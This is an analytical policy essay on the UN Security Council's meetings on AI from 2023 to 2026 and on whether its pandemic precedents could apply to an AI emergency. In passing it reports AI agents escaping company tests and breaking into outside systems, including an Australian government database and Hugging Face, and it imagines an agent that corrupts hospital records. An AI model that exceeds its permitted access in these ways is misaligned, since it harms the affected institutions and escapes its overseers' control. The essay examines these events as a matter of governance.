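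Even the original proposal would have addressed only part of the delay in 2020. An automatic meeting of governments and agencies in early February might have organized supplies sooner and embarrassed the Council into meeting before April. But it would have done little to shorten the 83 days between the Council's first meeting and its resolution, when members argued over a text that any permanent member could veto.

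Article 99 of the Charter already lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. The Council's president is then supposed to call a meeting, but Binder and Golub note that the president can hold off if the members seem to disagree.

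## What has the Council done about AI?

AI, like HIV/AIDS, reached the Security Council because a permanent member holding the presidency chose it as a theme. Britain called the first meeting in July 2023. The United States, South Korea and France later did the same, and in November 2026 the Council held a wider debate on technology and conflict. As of early December 2026, the Council does not appear to have adopted any resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI.

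| Date | Who called it | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | AI and peace and security |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | AI and peace and security |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Safety risks from increasingly capable AI |
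| 24 November 2026 | Held during Latvia's presidency | Open debate | Resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change |

Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) counts the British meeting as the first formal one on AI and the American meeting as the second, which makes the South Korean debate the third. The total is higher if it includes related events. The Council held a briefing on technology and security in May 2022. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an informal Arria-formula meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea organized another on AI in April 2025.

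### The nearest thing to a text

Council members have agreed on general language about technology. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies* lists a presidential statement on science, technology and innovation, written by Switzerland and dated 21 October 2024. On 11 September 2026 members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the talks had reportedly been tense, partly because of new language on technology. Neither statement was mainly about AI.

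The closest attempt was a joint statement on AI by four members acting on their own. Slovenia issued it with Denmark, France and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's Council term. According to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and security, promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate", and said that uses of AI must comply with international law. They took no position on how the world should govern AI.

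The Stimson Center thinks this vagueness is useful because it lets interested members follow the subject without a fight about whether the Council has authority over it. But the statement commits only the four governments that signed it, of which France was the only permanent member.

### What members heard before 2026

James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, chaired the July 2023 meeting. Secretary-General Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body that would help govern AI and monitor compliance with agreed rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told members that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. Russia doubted that enough was known about the risks to treat AI as a threat to international stability.

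The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the second meeting in December 2024. According to the United Nations transcript, he warned that AI could make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that a malfunctioning weapon could start a conflict by accident. He said the United States was "committed to mobilizing a collective response" and praised the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that governments had adopted that September. The remedies he described were voluntary promises by American companies and a code of conduct from the G7, neither of which involved the Council.

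Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta and one of Blinken's two outside experts, said there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, probably within the next decade or two, but to remain under human control. He wanted governments to keep regulation from hindering open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The other expert, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, proposed an international network of AI research institutes that would also set norms for responsible development.

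According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the third meeting, a three-hour open debate that was the main event of his country's Council presidency. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave members a much more pessimistic assessment than LeCun had, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He said that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most intellectual tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to make such systems reliably follow instructions.

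Bengio described three dangers. A few companies or countries could gain overwhelming power, criminals or terrorists could misuse AI, and people could lose control of AI systems and be unable to direct, correct or stop them. He thought governments should plan for loss of control even if it was unlikely. He also said that rival states would need ways to check that others were keeping their promises, as they do with nuclear weapons, and that researchers were working on hardware and software for this.

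The other speakers had different priorities. Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued for smaller and cheaper models, because a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced ones. Lee warned of a "silicon curtain" between countries with the technology and those without it. The Stimson Center found that many developing countries shared this fear of being left behind.

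Members had therefore heard about loss of control a year before France made it a main subject. In these early meetings they had to divide their attention between it and autonomous weapons, disinformation, energy use and unequal access. A theme that broad gives every government something to say, but it is a poor basis for a resolution because supporters of action do not all want the same thing.

### Four briefings on 23 September 2026

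French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired a Council meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it the Council's first meeting focused specifically on those risks. In the months before the meeting, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from companies' tests or entered outside computer systems, including an Australian government database, without permission.

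Bengio briefed the Council again, this time as co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The other three briefers were chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, so the Council heard from the heads of both companies.

All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

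| Briefer | On reporting incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities |
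| Dario Amodei | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common safety tests |
| Clément Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full records of what an agent did | More use of open-source AI |

This is the clearest request the Council has received about AI. It is also modest, since a government can report an incident without agreeing to limit what its companies build. The four would probably disagree about the details. Delangue wanted companies to disclose an agent's full record so that others could learn from it, while Altman spoke of secure channels between governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure.

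Amodei built his proposals around what rivals might accept, starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI for biological weapons. The Council has already done part of this in resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep biological weapons from terrorists, however the weapons are designed. Amodei's other proposals would be harder to carry out, because inspectors verifying a commitment about frontier AI would need some access to models that companies and governments guard closely.

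Altman said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. How well such a rule works depends on who judges the evidence. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported that he also told members that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

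Bengio was more critical of the companies. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He said the companies had "told us they would slow down if they could", but he rejected the argument that competition forces them to keep going and said they could slow down.

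He is right that it is not inevitable that companies will train larger models, and a licensing system, which he also called for, would restrain all the companies in a country at once. But a company or country that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, which is a reason to want an international agreement. Both Bengio and the executives asked for more international cooperation.

Unlike the others, Delangue thought the main danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers could outmatch defenders and a handful of companies and countries could hold an advantage over all others. He also warned against science-fiction imagery that could frighten the public. His company, Hugging Face, had used a Chinese model to defend itself in July because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Restrictions can hamper defenders, but a model that refuses less is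 also more useful to attackers. Hugging Face depends on open-source AI, while Altman's and Amodei's companies sell access to closed models, so all three had a commercial interest in this question.

### What the permanent members wanted

France made a legal argument for the Council's involvement, saying that AI makes it easier to obtain expert knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This is a sensible way to bring AI within the Council's mandate, because members already accept that the spread of biological and chemical weapons threatens peace. The argument fits misuse by people much better than loss of control over AI, where there might be no attacker and no weapon.

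*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, summarizes the speeches of all five permanent members. Barrot said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged governments to write rules together within the UN and set up a global system for governing AI. The British foreign secretary said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and its makers transparent, and get better at guarding against accidents. He said countries would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation.

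The United States sent Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office. He said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His speech differed greatly from Blinken's 21 months earlier. Donald Trump had since become president, and his administration had changed American policy on international cooperation over AI, as it had on the WHO.

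According to 尚 and 谭, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports sharper language from Fu, who warned against major powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", a remark plainly aimed at the United States. He also wanted more cooperation on open-source models and more public oversight of technology companies.

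Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI meant first of all ensuring human control over it. But he wanted each state to set its own controls, and said that any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Requiring consensus could let a single government hold up an agreement in any forum, including those where Russia has no veto.

The main division therefore involved more than the United States and China. The American and Russian positions on who should make the rules were close, since both left control with national governments. France and China both wanted a larger international role, although France was concerned that the technology was moving too fast, while China was concerned partly that the United States was ahead. Britain supported regulation but, in the published summaries, did not say that the Council should provide it.

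Some elected members wanted the Council to do more. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organizing a collective defence. He argued that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He also warned against both too much regulation and too little.

Published accounts of the meeting mention no agreed text. A presidential statement would have needed the consent of both France, which wanted global rules, and the United States, which had just rejected them. A statement limited to incident reporting might have had a better chance, but there is no public sign that France proposed one.

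### A deal between Washington and Beijing

Outside the Council, the United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow" deal on AI incidents. The Center describes the deal as one of three levels on which AI governance was moving that week, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes.

The deal helps explain what Kratsios objected to. The United States was willing to cooperate with its main rival on AI incidents, so it objected to global institutions with authority over AI rather than to all international agreements. China criticized American dominance in the Council but still made a practical arrangement with the American government.

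A bilateral deal has advantages for these two countries. They lead AI development, so a deal between them covers much of the industry. They do not have to persuade thirteen other Council members or defend each compromise in public. They may also be more willing to share sensitive details with each other than with the whole Council.

Under a deal between two rivals, other governments have no vote on what counts as an incident and no automatic right to hear about one, even if it affects their own systems, as Australia's experience shows it can. The shared mechanism that Bengio proposed would be for all countries. A deal between two rivals is also fragile, since either can stop taking part when relations worsen.

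The channel between the United States and China could make a Council resolution on AI either less or more likely. It gives the two governments less reason to want a resolution and other members less leverage over them. But permanent members often settle a text among themselves before others see it, as they did with resolution 1540. If the United States and China agree on a definition of a serious AI incident, a later Council text could include it, and neither would have an obvious reason to veto wording it had already accepted.

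### The November debate and a new expert group

On 24 November 2026 the Council returned to a broader theme, discussing AI alongside drones and disinformation. Guterres made his most specific requests yet on frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He asked governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of assessing and verifying their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also asked them to work towards an international framework with independent oversight, and to hold AI companies accountable as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines.

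He told members that the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilizing international peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility. But most of his warnings were about people using AI against one another. He spoke of algorithms that help choose targets, the possible use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons, false information that makes peace talks harder, and a race for minerals and energy.

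These appeals had already shown limited effect. In December 2024 Guterres had told the Council that governments must agree on new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. The week before the November debate, about 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding agreement, Global Issues reported.

The more practical development came on 18 November, when an informal Council expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time. In March, Security Council Report had recommended a group with almost the same name, so its proposal probably had some influence. The group lets diplomats hear regularly from specialists and work out how technology affects the conflicts they already deal with.

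An informal expert group cannot adopt decisions for the Council, and experience with climate change suggests that expectations should be modest. Council members had been meeting in an informal expert group on climate and security since 2020, but Russia still vetoed the climate resolution in December 2021. Such a group can improve members' knowledge, but Russia objected to the Council having a general role on climate change at all.

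### Why researchers think the Council is unprepared

Two studies published in 2026 reached similar conclusions about the Council's readiness. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from the Center on International Cooperation, calls the Council "aware but unwired", meaning that it has debated AI repeatedly but has no regular way to act on what it hears. The center identifies five gaps and makes proposals that broadly match them.

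| Gap | Proposal |
|---|---|
| The Council has no structured access to technical experts on AI risks | Regular briefings on AI |
| Its work on particular countries does not consistently consider AI | Include AI risks in the analysis of each conflict |
| Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible | Use expert bodies more to monitor violations that involve technology |
| It has not worked out when AI could be a threat to the peace under Article 39 | Clarify how AI relates to such a finding and to Chapter VII measures |
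| It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work | Use AI more in conflict prevention and peace operations, with safeguards |

The third gap is especially difficult because the founders designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors, usually governments and armed groups. Security Council Report explains that this design works badly for digital attacks because the evidence may be scattered across several countries, and tracing an attack to a computer does not reveal who ordered it. To hold a state responsible under international law, an accuser must also show a clear connection, such as control, funding or at least knowing tolerance. An AI agent that acts against its instructions adds another problem, since investigators may know which company built it and still find that nobody intended the attack.

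This is also relevant to the fourth gap. Article 39 does not require an attacker, so the Council could in theory find that an AI system out of human control was a threat to the peace. Members have not discussed in detail what evidence they would need, what action they would order, or who would have to take it. Working this out in advance would save time in an emergency, but governments may prefer to leave it vague, since the most advanced AI companies are in countries with a veto.

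The center does not expect the Council to create a new body or agenda item on AI, because it thinks the permanent members disagree too much. Since no member can veto a new agenda item, this is a judgement about politics, and a reasonable one after the September meeting. The center therefore recommends adapting what the Council already has. It expects permanent members to resist limits on military AI they are developing, and suggests starting with the use of AI in conflict prevention and peacekeeping. Members had already held an informal dialogue on such uses on 2 September 2026.

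That is probably the easiest place to start, but it would do little about the danger that France raised three weeks later. Using AI to predict violence does not help a peacekeeping mission respond when an AI system escapes from its developer. The proposals for technical briefings and for clarifying Article 39 are more relevant to loss of control, and the Article 39 proposal is likely to meet more resistance than the briefings.

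Security Council Report puts more weight on acting early. It argues that the risks of a new technology may not be fully visible until its makers have deployed it widely, when it is harder to contain. Besides the expert group, it recommends that the UN Secretariat keep a guide to technology-related wording that members have already accepted, so that negotiators do not have to start again each time. It also suggests that interested members make voluntary commitments to keep the subject on the agenda, and that they use existing working methods to raise serious incidents when a formal discussion is difficult.

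The center also sees value in the debates themselves. It argues that repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council contributes to customary international law, which develops when states consistently follow a practice and accept it as legally required. The argument is plausible for human control over weapons, which many governments endorse in similar words. It is much weaker for international oversight of frontier AI, because the American and Russian speeches of 23 September in the same record would count as evidence against such a rule.

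The Council could seek technical advice from bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and published a brief on misbehaving AI agents just before the September meeting. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where all countries can discuss policy. Guterres told the Council in November that the panel gives every government the same evidence to work from. But the Council has no standing arrangement to receive the panel's findings, and it heard from Bengio in September because France invited him. The Council could arrange regular briefings by the panel without adopting a resolution.

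## How far does the pandemic record apply to AI?

Several authors have compared an AI emergency to a pandemic, mostly to argue that governments should prepare for one. The fullest comparison is in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British think tank Chatham House. They write that borders do little to stop the spread of either infectious diseases or threats on computer networks, and they call COVID-19 the "failure mode" that governments must avoid in an AI crisis. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* treats the International Health Regulations and the treaties on nuclear accidents as models, and argues that governments already have the legal tools but need to agree how to use them. Security Council Report cites the Ebola and COVID-19 resolutions as evidence that a threat to the peace need not involve violence.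 None of these works compares the Council's health resolutions with its meetings on AI, so that comparison rests on inference.

### What the two dangers have in common

The dangers of pandemics and AI both cross borders. According to The News International, Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that AI acting outside human control was a danger that "none can contain alone", which governments could also say of a new virus.

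Pandemics and AI accidents can also spread faster than diplomats can respond. In 2014, Ebola cases could double almost twice between the time the WHO raised the alarm and the time the Council voted. Software can spread much faster. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Even after the attacks of September 2001, the Council took more than two weeks to issue orders to governments. It would probably be able to address only the aftermath of an AI accident, unless the harm continued or recurred.

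Early evidence is uncertain in both pandemics and AI accidents, but for different reasons. Doctors facing a new disease do not yet know how it spreads or how many people it will kill. After an AI accident, the company may know fairly quickly what its system did, because it keeps records, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

Finally, pandemics and AI accidents can both lead governments to blame the country of origin. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from COVID-19 that a crisis is least likely to produce lasting cooperation when its origins are contested, its experts have become politicized, and governments can blame particular actors instead of admitting a shared weakness. An accident with a frontier model could easily meet all three conditions.

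### What is different about AI

| Feature | In a pandemic | With frontier AI | Effect on Council action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Could be anywhere | Usually a company in the United States or China | Harder |
| Value | Nobody wants the disease | Governments want its benefits and the power it brings | Harder |
| Control | Nobody can switch off a virus | Makers can change or withdraw a model they run | Easier to find a useful request |
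| Reporting | States must notify the WHO | No worldwide duty | Harder |
| Practical help | Field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft | No comparable reserve, though fixes travel instantly | Harder than for Ebola, perhaps no harder than for COVID-19 |

The difference in origin probably matters most. The 2014 Ebola epidemic began in a country that had no veto and wanted help. COVID-19 began in China, which has a veto, and the Council acted much more slowly. A frontier AI accident would usually be closer to the COVID-19 case, because both countries that lead the industry have vetoes. But once a company publishes a model, anyone can run it, so a criminal whom no government defends could use a Chinese model to do harm from a third country. The Council would find that case easier, provided its members blamed the user and not the company that made the model.

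Nearly all governments want more AI, whereas none wanted COVID-19 to spread. At the Council's debate in September 2025, France and Britain said AI could give peacekeepers earlier warning of violence, and Kenya and Guyana said it could help health systems, according to the Stimson Center. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many poorer countries care more about access to AI than about regulating it, while the United States and China each see it as a source of national advantage. Many countries that do not build AI could therefore oppose a text that would slow it down. In this respect AI is more like climate change than disease. Goodwin notes that other Council members and many developing countries shared China and Russia's objections to Council action on climate, which was not true of the quarrel over COVID-19.

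AI differs from a virus in that its makers can change it. A company can restrict a model or switch it off on its own servers, and its government can order the company to do so. This should make it easier for the Council to make useful requests, and it might give sanctions a purpose. Goodwin argues that coercion is of little use against most non-traditional threats because no state's wrongdoing causes them, but she allows an exception for a state that is particularly uncooperative or negligent. A government that refused to make a company stop a dangerous system might fit that exception, but the Council could not impose sanctions on it if it had a veto.

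The makers' control also has limits. A company cannot recall copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and a fix does not help people who don't install it. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many organizations, including Britain's National Health Service (NHS), had not yet updated their systems.

### Reporting accidents and sending help

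Patel and George write in *Updating the International Health Regulations* that the IHR oblige 196 states to notify the WHO of possible international emergencies. AI has only a patchwork of regional, national and voluntary rules. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in these rules by drawing up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applying them to ten incidents, including a cyber-espionage campaign and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

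Gomez and colleagues found that existing AI rules, including the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, generally require a report only after harm has occurred. Under the International Health Regulations, by contrast, a government must report a single case of smallpox or SARS without waiting to see whether it spreads. California's law treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues would escalate a few kinds of event immediately, including a developer's loss of control over its model, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

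Without a general duty to report, Council members might hear about an accident late, or only from a government with a stake in how it is described. Australia said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government system and that it had learned of this only months later, The News International reported. But a duty to report would not guarantee prompt reports. According to Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer*, an independent panel found that China had failed to give the WHO early information about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan. When South Africa shared information about the omicron variant, several rich countries banned travellers from southern Africa. An AI company that expected to face lawsuits and lose customers would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

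Practical help is also harder to organize for AI. In 2014 the Council could call for field hospitals and aircraft because armies and charities had them. For an AI accident, it would have to call on national cybersecurity agencies, AI safety institutes and the companies' own engineers. A study for the UN's peacekeeping department described possible missions with "digital blue helmets", specialists working in cyberspace, but this is only an idea so far. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* cites the humanitarian "cluster" system, which names a lead agency in advance for each kind of relief, such as shelter or health, but no similar system exists for AI.

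The gap is smaller when the comparison is with COVID-19. Goodwin points out that the Council could not realistically ask for medical supplies in 2020, because most countries needed what they had. A country that shares a software fix still has it, and an engineer can send the fix to a thousand hospitals at once.

### The case for using the precedent

The best argument for applying the health precedent to AI starts from the Council's mandate. In 2014 all fifteen members agreed that the Ebola outbreak, a danger with no attacker, threatened international peace, and nothing in the Charter limits the Council to particular weapons or technologies. In their presidential statement of October 2024, members also said they were committed to taking scientific advances into account more systematically. Russia can object, as it did in the 2025 debate on AI, that the Council would duplicate work done elsewhere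 in the UN, and it can veto a resolution on those grounds.

Council attention can also bring in help. Governments came to the 2014 Ebola meeting with pledges, and Goodwin thinks the Council's response to AIDS arguably showed the world how serious the epidemic was. She adds that member states must consider even non-binding recommendations in good faith. A meeting on an AI accident might similarly push companies to publish what they know, or richer states to lend experts. However, unlike the governments that helped in 2014, the countries with the most AI expertise might have something to hide, because their own companies might be at fault.

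A third argument is that the Council has passed modest texts despite doubts about its role. The AIDS resolution of 2000 passed by focusing on peacekeepers, and a resolution on AI could be limited to protecting hospitals or naming emergency contacts. But cybersecurity is much closer to AI than HIV is, and the Council's experience there is less encouraging. In 2021 Estonia drafted a presidential statement that expressed concern about malicious use of digital technology and recognized progress in the General Assembly. According to Security Council Report, members generally supported its aims, but they disagreed about how international law applies in cyberspace and feared interfering with the Assembly's talks. Estonia dropped the statement. A resolution might have done better, since members with doubts could have abstained.

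Some evidence from outside health also suggests that rivals can cooperate when one of them is plainly to blame. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in the Soviet Union, a permanent member of the Security Council, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with producing binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. One of these requires governments to give early notice of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. But governments negotiated the conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had the expertise. Chernobyl therefore suggests that a disaster could lead to a duty to report AI accidents, but it gives little reason to think that the Security Council would create that duty.

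### The case against it

The Council handled disease best when it asked governments for things they were willing to give. On frontier AI, it would often have to ask powerful governments to reveal or restrict something they value. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements.

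The closest parallel to AI in the health record is the Security Council's 2014 call to lift travel restrictions on West Africa. Governments had domestic reasons to keep the restrictions, and many did, so the call was among the least successful parts of that record.

Supporters of the precedent can answer that the United States and China have already found a reason to cooperate, since they made a separate deal on AI incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that crises are more likely to produce lasting cooperation when they hurt all the major powers equally, in a field with respected experts and working institutions. They cite the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks failed in all the major economies at once. An AI accident that hit banks or hospitals in both countries might meet these conditions better than COVID-19 did. This is a good argument for accidents that harm both powers,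 but it gives little reason to expect cooperation when an accident hits hospitals only in a group of small states.

Goodwin, who does not discuss AI, concludes from COVID-19 that the world should not rely mainly on the Council to manage non-traditional threats. She expects the Council to have more trouble with climate change, which has many sources, than with a disease with a single source. Frontier AI falls in between because it has few makers and many users. She still thinks the Council could serve as a "safety net", dealing with displaced people and conflicts over scarce resources if other climate efforts failed. In a similar role for AI, the Council would leave safety standards to other bodies and step in when an accident threatened to cause a conflict between states. This role is smaller than the health precedent might justify, but closer to the work members agree the Council should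 do.

### Are the terrorism and weapons resolutions better models?

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are better models than the pandemic resolutions for what the Council might order. Both required every government to pass laws controlling private people and groups. Most frontier AI companies are also private, and each has a government that can regulate it. The Council could in principle require all states to make companies report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Members adopted Resolution 1540 largely to prevent attacks that had not happened, which weakens the objection that the Council acts on non-traditional threats only after many deaths.

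The political agreement behind Resolution 1540 would be much harder to repeat for AI. That resolution targeted terrorists and smugglers and left the permanent members' own nuclear weapons alone, whereas a similar resolution on frontier AI would mainly affect American and Chinese companies. The American and Chinese governments might more readily support an order to keep advanced models away from terrorists, which would protect their lead as well as everyone's safety. Other governments could resent this. Many disliked having fifteen states make law for the rest when the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, and Guyana and Somalia warned the Council about "digital colonialism" in 2025, according to the Stimson Center.

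The better precedent depends on the kind of danger. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, resolution 1540 would already cover much of the case. If an AI system caused harm that nobody intended, the health resolutions would be more relevant, because there would be no terrorist to act against.

### A hypothetical case: an AI agent damages hospitals

Suppose that an American company's AI agent gets into software that hospitals use in several countries. It corrupts patient records and disables equipment, and some patients die. Nobody seems to have intended this. (If the company were Chinese, much the same steps would follow with the two governments' roles reversed.)

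The WannaCry cyberattack gives some idea of the disruption. It affected about a third of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, and cost the NHS £92 million. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice did not reach them early enough.

Any affected state could ask the Council for a meeting, ideally with a Council member's support. If anyone objected, the request would need nine votes, but nobody could veto it. Security Council Report describes two earlier cases that suggest how the Council might respond. After communication devices exploded across Lebanon on 17 and 18 September 2024, killing civilians, Lebanon asked for an emergency meeting, Algeria took up the request, and the Council met on 20 September. A cyberattack on Georgia in October 2019 got less attention. It hit government offices, courts and media, and Georgia wrote to the Council the following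 February without formally requesting a meeting. Members discussed the attack in private on 5 March, partly because its scale was limited, and agreed on no text. Deaths in several countries would make the hospital case more like Lebanon's.

Establishing the facts would be harder than getting the Council to meet. The hospitals would know what had broken and the company would have records of what its agent did, but neither would see the whole chain of events. The American government could demand the company's records. European governments might also learn something, because the EU's code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Council has no investigators for such a case, and the UN's scientific panel was set up to assess research rather than investigate accidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic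 AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers announce in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what security measures each would trigger. If the company had done so, Council members could at least compare what it did with what it had said it would do.

Members would soon argue about wording. "Attack" implies intent to harm and could lead to talk of self-defence, while "malfunction" implies no intent. Governments writing to the Council about serious cyber incidents have usually been careful about this, and none in the examples that Security Council Report reviews called an incident a use of force or an armed attack. The United States would probably resist any mention of itself, the company or "accountability". It would also prefer to say that the accident was "likely to endanger" peace, because a finding of a threat to the peace could open the way to sanctions. A reference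 to the UN's scientific panel could be as contentious as mentioning the WHO was in 2020.

The Council would have a fairly wide choice of measures on paper.

| Measure | Basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask states to share fixes and name emergency contacts | Recommendation | Nobody has to comply |
| Ask the United States to have the agent stopped and the records preserved | Recommendation | It suggests American responsibility |
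| Investigate | Article 34 | Investigators would need the company's records |
| Make every state require companies to report such incidents | Binding decision, probably under Chapter VII | The United States rejects global controls on AI |
| Order states to cut the agent's network connections | Article 41, which mentions "other means of communication" | Other services could fail too |
| Authorize a cyber operation to disable the agent | Article 42, on a disputed reading | The article mentions only air, sea and land forces |

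Each of the five permanent members could veto any of these measures. The Charter might require the United States, as a party to a dispute, to abstain on the milder ones, but permanent members have long ignored that rule.

### If the United States and China agree

Agreement is easiest to imagine if both American and Chinese hospitals are among the victims. In the first days, the two governments would exchange information through their own channel while the company tried to stop the agent. They would then bring the other members a short draft that calls the event an incident and names no country. The draft would ask governments to preserve evidence, send fixes to affected hospitals and use the UN's directory of contact points for digital incidents, in which 121 states had listed contacts by January 2026. It would also ask the Secretary-General to report back within a month.

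Russia might abstain because it doubts that the Council should deal with digital threats. But it could hardly object to the directory, which it urged Lebanon to use in 2024.

The Council could plausibly adopt this text within two or three weeks, judging by its second COVID-19 resolution and its counter-terrorism orders of 2001. Preparation would help, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft agreements before a crisis. Governments did this with an amendment limiting certain greenhouse gases, which was ready years before states agreed to it in 2016. The legal scholar Jon Truby wants a UN-backed plan with agreed triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorized channel for communication, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*.

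The emergency repairs would not depend on the resolution. An independent researcher stopped the spread of WannaCry the same day it hit the NHS, by buying a domain name. The resolution would matter more afterwards, when countries with few experts needed help checking their hospitals and governments were deciding whether to accept a lasting duty to report. The affected states would probably get no finding of fault and no promise of compensation, because the United States would have insisted on leaving both out.

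### If they blame each other

Suppose China calls the accident American negligence and demands an international inquiry with access to the model. The United States replies that Chinese hackers may have tampered with the agent. Outsiders cannot check either account without the company's records.

The meeting still takes place, and the affected states describe their losses. China then proposes a draft asking the United States to hand over the records, and the United States vetoes it or signals that it would. China does the same to an American draft condemning "malicious actors".

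Other members would look for neutral wording, as France and Tunisia did in 2020. They might leave out the cause and ask only for help for the hospitals. Even this could take months if the two powers fought over a minor phrase, and by then most hospitals would have restored or replaced their systems. The only public result might be a statement by a few members, as in 2020, when Estonia, Britain and the United States told reporters after a private discussion that Russian military intelligence was responsible for cyberattacks on Georgia. Russia denied it.

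Most of the practical work would move outside the Security Council. *Living Without an AI Kill Switch* recommends that G20 countries form expert groups on cyberattacks and biological threats before a crisis, and proceed even if the United States or China refuses to take part. These groups could share warnings and fixes, but they could not force an AI company to open its records. Governments could make that a condition of selling AI in their countries.

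The situation would become more dangerous if the two governments retaliated, for instance by blocking each other's AI services or hacking each other's companies. The Council would then face a dispute between states, the kind of problem its founders had in mind. It could call for restraint and offer mediation, but only if neither government wanted the confrontation enough to veto the text.
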